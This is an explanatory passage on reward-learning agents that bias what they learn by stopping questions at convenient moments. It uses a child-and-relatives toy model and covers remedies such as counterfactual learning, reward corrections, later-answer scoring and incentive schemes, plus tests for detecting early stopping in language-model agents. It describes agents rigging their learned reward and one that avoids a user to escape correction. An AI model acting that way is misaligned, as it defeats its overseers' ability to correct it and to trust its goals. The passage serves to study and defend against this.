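Thresholds and quotas limit what an agent can gain by reporting at a convenient moment, but the agent still decides when to stop. A designer can instead change what the agent is trying to learn, let someone else decide when it stops, or change how it earns its score. Each of these changes removes only some sources of gain.

### Learning what a default policy would have revealed

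In counterfactual learning, the right reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, whatever it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to the reward that a person wrote an hour ago, the agent can't change that reward. If the instruction refers to the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own note is no evidence of what a person would have written.

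Let π be the default policy and ρ the original learning process, which may be riggable. The probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ is

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | π, μ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The formula averages ρ's output over the histories that the default policy could produce in μ. The agent's own actions don't appear in the formula and affect only what the agent learns about which environment it is in, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

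Under the last-answer rule, with relatives who flip coins and a default of asking exactly three times, the right career is whatever the third relative would say. A child that stops after a first "easy" knows nothing about the third relative's answer, so it expects 5 from banking instead of the 10 it could give itself without this default. Hearing all three answers is worth 5.5, so the child no longer gains by stopping. Its target is still only a coin flip, because the design doesn't improve the answers.

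The default must therefore be a good one. In the grid experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was the correct one. If the default had been to ask nobody, the reward would have been an even mixture in every environment, and the agent would have taken the money every time. Everitt and Hutter give an example with a better default, in which an agent can push rocks or diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user will correct this if the agent visits. An agent that wants to preserve its present reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. A counterfactual learner whose default is to visit the user and stay there can predict the correction, so it gathers diamonds.

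That prediction requires a model of what would have happened, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the default is to ask one relative, whose word is final, and asking carries a penalty of 0.4. If the relative is equally likely to say "easy" or "hard", the answer is worth 0.5 and the child should ask. If the child wrongly puts the chance of "easy" at 70%, the answer seems worth only 0.3. The child then goes into banking without asking, so it never hears the answers that would correct its forecast. It expects 7 and gets 5 on average.

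According to Everitt and Hutter, an agent can learn such a model if the causes of the user's feedback are stable and work the same way in the actual and the imagined case. The method can need a lot of computation, and it may lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent plan as if its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop people from changing the process if it starts to cause trouble.

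### An algebraic correction

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a riggable process unriggable by adjusting the rewards. The correction starts from the average reward function that a default policy would lead to. For each action, it then computes

T = present average − average expected after the action

and adds T to every reward function the agent could learn after that action. The expected average is then the same whatever the agent does.

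Suppose a child follows the last-answer rule and can ask at most two questions, its relatives answer by coin flip, and the default is to stop after one answer. Let B be the banker reward function and D the doctor one. After a first answer of "easy", the current average is B and the expected average after another question is ½B + ½D, so the correction for asking again is ½B − ½D. After a first answer of "hard", the correction is ½D − ½B.

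| Answers | Original reward function | Corrected reward function | Best career and its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy, then stop | B | B | banking, 10 |
| easy, easy | B | 3/2 B − 1/2 D | banking, 15 |
| easy, hard | D | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | banking, 5 |
| hard, then stop | D | D | medicine, 1 |
| hard, easy | B | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | banking, 5 |
| hard, hard | D | 3/2 D − 1/2 B | medicine, 1.5 |

The child can no longer raise its average estimate by asking again only after "hard". But some of the corrected rewards lie outside the original range, a problem Armstrong and colleagues point out with their own example. After two "easy" answers, the reward function is the same mixture that appeared earlier when both parents said "banker", and no relative asked for it in either case.

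The correction also fails to remove the suspicious behaviour. After "easy", another question yields 15 or 5, averaging 10, the same as stopping. After "hard", another question yields 5 or 1.5, averaging 3.25, compared with 1 for stopping. A child that faces even a tiny penalty for asking therefore stops after "easy" and continues after "hard". All the answers are still coin flips, yet before penalties this plan has a nominal value of 6.625, compared with 7.75 without the correction and 5.5 for a single question.

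### Taking the decision away from the agent

A simpler remedy is to fix the number of questions before the child starts. The last-answer and running-share rules then leave the average unchanged, and a child facing a parent's threshold can't stop at the first good moment. The child may still be wrong about how reliable its relatives are, and may still be able to choose whom to ask. A fixed number also wastes questions. A child that chooses its own career gains no more from three compulsory questions than from a plan that averages two.

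Li, Gong and colleagues measured this waste in a language-model agent that turns vague requests into database queries (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026). They told the agent how many clarifying questions to ask before it submitted its query. The query gave the correct result 64.9% of the time with two questions and 88.9% with ten. When told to ask ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 questions about ambiguities that the benchmark had marked as important, 2.9 about details that didn't matter, and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

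Their own system, PlanPool, gives the agent more freedom. The agent lists its questions after exploring the database, and it can't submit a query until it has asked or explicitly dropped each one. It asked about 87.5% of the important ambiguities, compared with 80.8% for an agent simply told to make a plan. An agent could still drop an inconvenient question, but the decision would be visible.

A separate party could also decide when to stop. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that decides how many tools an agent may use on a task. It weighs the value of having every necessary tool against the tools' costs. In a live test on retail customer service, it cut the number of information-gathering tools from 7 to 4.4 with a comparable success rate. The layer decides before any tool runs, so it can't stop in response to an early result. It also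 assigns every task the same value, so easy tasks get no special treatment. But a separate party that earned the child's nominal value would have the same reason as the child to stop at a convenient moment.

The stopping rule also matters. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared two ways for a robot to judge whether people have given it enough feedback. One measures how uncertain the robot is about the reward. The other, which they found more reliable, estimates how far the robot's behaviour might fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one.

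This scaling would remove the child's unequal thresholds. Choosing medicine when banking is right loses 10, compared with an average of 5 for choosing at random. Choosing banking when medicine is right loses 1, compared with 0.5. Each mistake loses twice as much as choosing at random, so both count as a shortfall of 2. If the rule demands 90% confidence of avoiding them, the child needs two more answers favouring one career than the other, whichever career that is. The scaling therefore suits only a designer who thinks both mistakes are equally bad.

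### Scoring by later answers

A child can inflate its nominal value because its own estimate determines its score. A designer can prevent this by asking another relative after the child has stopped asking questions and chosen a career, then scoring the choice using only that relative's answer.

The new answer may be wrong, so the score has to allow for errors. If relatives answer correctly 80% of the time, the designer can give the banker reward function a weight of 4/3 after "easy" and −1/3 after "hard". When banking is right, the average weight is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. When medicine is right, the average is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. The doctor reward function gets the remaining weight, so the two weights always add up to 1. A child in banking scores 13.3 after "easy" and −3.3 after "hard", and its average score equals its true value.

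This can work even if the 80% figure is wrong. The engineer who compared three plans used relatives who were right only 60% of the time. When the plans are scored by later answers, the two that involve asking each get 4.01 and never asking gets 5. The engineer would now pick never asking, which has the highest true value but came last by nominal value.

The main drawback is the need for extra questions. A single score can vary by almost 17 points, so the engineer needs many cases to compare plans. Any mistakes the later relatives make must also be independent of the earlier relatives' mistakes. If the later relatives repeat what earlier ones said, they will confirm the child's errors, and if the child can influence them, it can manipulate its score again.

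### Paying the agent to keep learning

Economists have studied how to reward a forecaster who might otherwise stop too soon. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models an expert who can look for evidence about a future event in each period, at a cost. The event might be a start-up meeting its targets. Nobody else can see whether the expert is looking or what it finds. The expert then receives a reward of fixed value, such as an endorsement, with a probability that depends on its report and on what happens. If the scheme rewards correct predictions of the likelier outcome too generously, the expert may prefer to stop looking and report that outcome.

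The child example shows why a single good scheme is hard to find. Suppose the child's only reward is a payment for its report, and someone will eventually learn which career was right. The table gives the value of one more 80% answer under three schemes.

| Payment | Value of a question at b = 0.5 | Value of a question at b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for correctly naming either career | 0.30 | 0 |
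| 0.25 for correctly naming banking, 1 for correctly naming medicine | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 minus the squared error of the reported probability | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Equal payments give an undecided child a strong reason to ask, but no reason to continue once it is 80% sure of banking. Paying more for medicine fixes that but removes the undecided child's incentive to ask. The squared-error payment, a standard way to score forecasts, encourages questions in both cases, but less strongly.

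Li and Libgober ask whether payments that depend on the date of the report can do better than a fixed scheme. They prove that a fixed scheme is enough in three situations: when failing to find evidence doesn't change the expert's belief, when any evidence found settles the matter, and when evidence can only move the belief in one direction. Outside these, a scheme that changes over time can sometimes keep the expert working longer. The reward for finding nothing should never rise over time, because if it did, the expert could do no work and lie about it.

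The model assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known. But nobody observes which career is right for the child, so the payments would have to depend on later answers, which are noisy. The model is also designed to maximize learning and doesn't account for the burden on the people who answer. And a child that wants to go to banking school for its own sake will respond to the payments only if they outweigh that wish.

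### Swapping which reward is easy

A tester who sees a child stop after "easy" can't tell whether it stopped because it likes the answer or because another question would take too much effort. To find out, the tester can run the same case twice with the same answers but swap the rewards in the second run, so that medicine gives a reward of 10 and banking a reward of 1.

Even a well-designed child may change its behaviour after the swap, so the tester needs to know how much change the penalty for asking questions would cause by itself. Suppose the child has heard one 80% answer and can accept a penalty to learn the truth for certain. Certainty is worth 0.2 if the answer favoured the easy reward and 0.8 if it favoured the hard one.

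| Penalty for certainty | After an answer favouring the easy reward | After an answer favouring the hard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | ask | ask |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | stop | ask |
| Above 0.8 | stop | stop |

Penalties below 0.2 are the most informative, because the child should always ask at those levels. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, and 40 of 100 children stop asking when the answer favours banking but none stop when it favours medicine. If the pattern reverses after the swap, the children are stopping because the reward is easy, not because of the penalty or a general preference for banking.

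The tester could also raise the easy reward from 10 to 100. This shouldn't affect when a child stops after "easy", because its threshold there doesn't depend on the size of the easy reward. If more children stop after "easy", question costs can't explain the increase.

This test would detect a child that stops asking as soon as it can get permission for the easy career. It would miss a child that is wrong about its relatives, because that child expects no gain from stopping and stops only when the penalties predict that it will.

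### Asking again after the agent stops

The tester can catch that mistake by recording the child's estimate when it stops and then continuing to ask relatives. The child that overrates its 60% relatives stops after one "easy" with b = 0.8, but b should be 0.6. It expects 68% of the next answers to be "easy", but only 52% will be. With 100 children, that gap is about three times the standard error, so one extra question per child is enough to detect the mistake.

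A tester can measure the error directly by asking more questions. Even with relatives this unreliable, the majority of 101 further answers identifies the right career about 98% of the time. Of 100 children who stopped at 80%, the tester would find that about 60 should become bankers.

The tester should group the children by their final estimates, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

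*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) similarly tests a method that finds a person's preferred option by asking them to compare pairs of options. The method stops when a bound on its estimated risk of losing more than 5% of the best option's value falls to 10%, or when it runs out of questions. Of the runs that stopped because of the bound, 0.4% lost more than 5% in one setting and 1.8% did in a noisier one. Both rates are well below 10%, so the stopping rule was stricter than it needed to be.

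A calibrated child can pass this test and still exploit a parent's threshold, because when it says it is 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. The reward swap is better at detecting this exploitation.

### When language-model agents stop asking

Recent studies show that language models often ask too few clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), assistants scored an average of 24.2% on asking them when they should. Four of the newest models at the time scored between 62.2% and 81.4%, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites another benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, which found that ten language models all asked too few questions and that the problem worsened as conversations went on.

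*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,251 problems with missing information. The models nearly always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. The paper scores premature stopping separately from the correctness of the final answer, because a lucky guess can hide it. On an earlier medical benchmark, one model was right in roughly 60–70% of cases without asking anything.

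Li and colleagues looked more closely at why an agent stops asking questions, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent and the simulated user. When told to plan its questions, the agent planned an average of 4.1 per request but asked only 3.3. It often became confident after a few answers, or after finding something in the database, and skipped the rest without saying so. Overconfidence would explain this without any preference for an easy task.

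In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a study of software development, models usually stopped asking questions after a few rounds but tended to continue for longer when the user was vague. Stopping early can sometimes work well. The *VISTA* (2026) system, which infers people's values from survey answers, stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions on one survey and still got 93.5% of the benefit of the full questionnaire.

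None of these studies appears to have varied how easy the inferred goal was to satisfy. Feng and colleagues varied the cost of tools, and Li and colleagues varied the number of questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user who cares about the number of questions and how closely the result matches their preferences, but not about how hard those preferences are to meet. Huang and colleagues came closest by giving models the same starting information with different hidden answers, some of which took fewer questions to identify. But an answer that is easy to identify may still set a goal that is hard to satisfy. The studies therefore show that language-model agents often stop asking questions too soon, but not whether they do so more often when the answers favour an easy goal.

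The database task could be adapted to test whether an agent stops asking questions once its reward looks easy. Suppose a user asks an agent to "rank the products", which could mean by price or by profit. In one version of the database, price is a single column and profit requires a long calculation across several tables. In the other version, the difficulty is reversed. The simulated user gives the same partial hints in both, and the tester checks whether the agent stops asking more often when the hints favour the simpler query. Li and colleagues already exclude requests that the agent can't handle even with every clarification. The same filter would help here, since an agent might otherwise avoid the harder query only because it couldn't write it.
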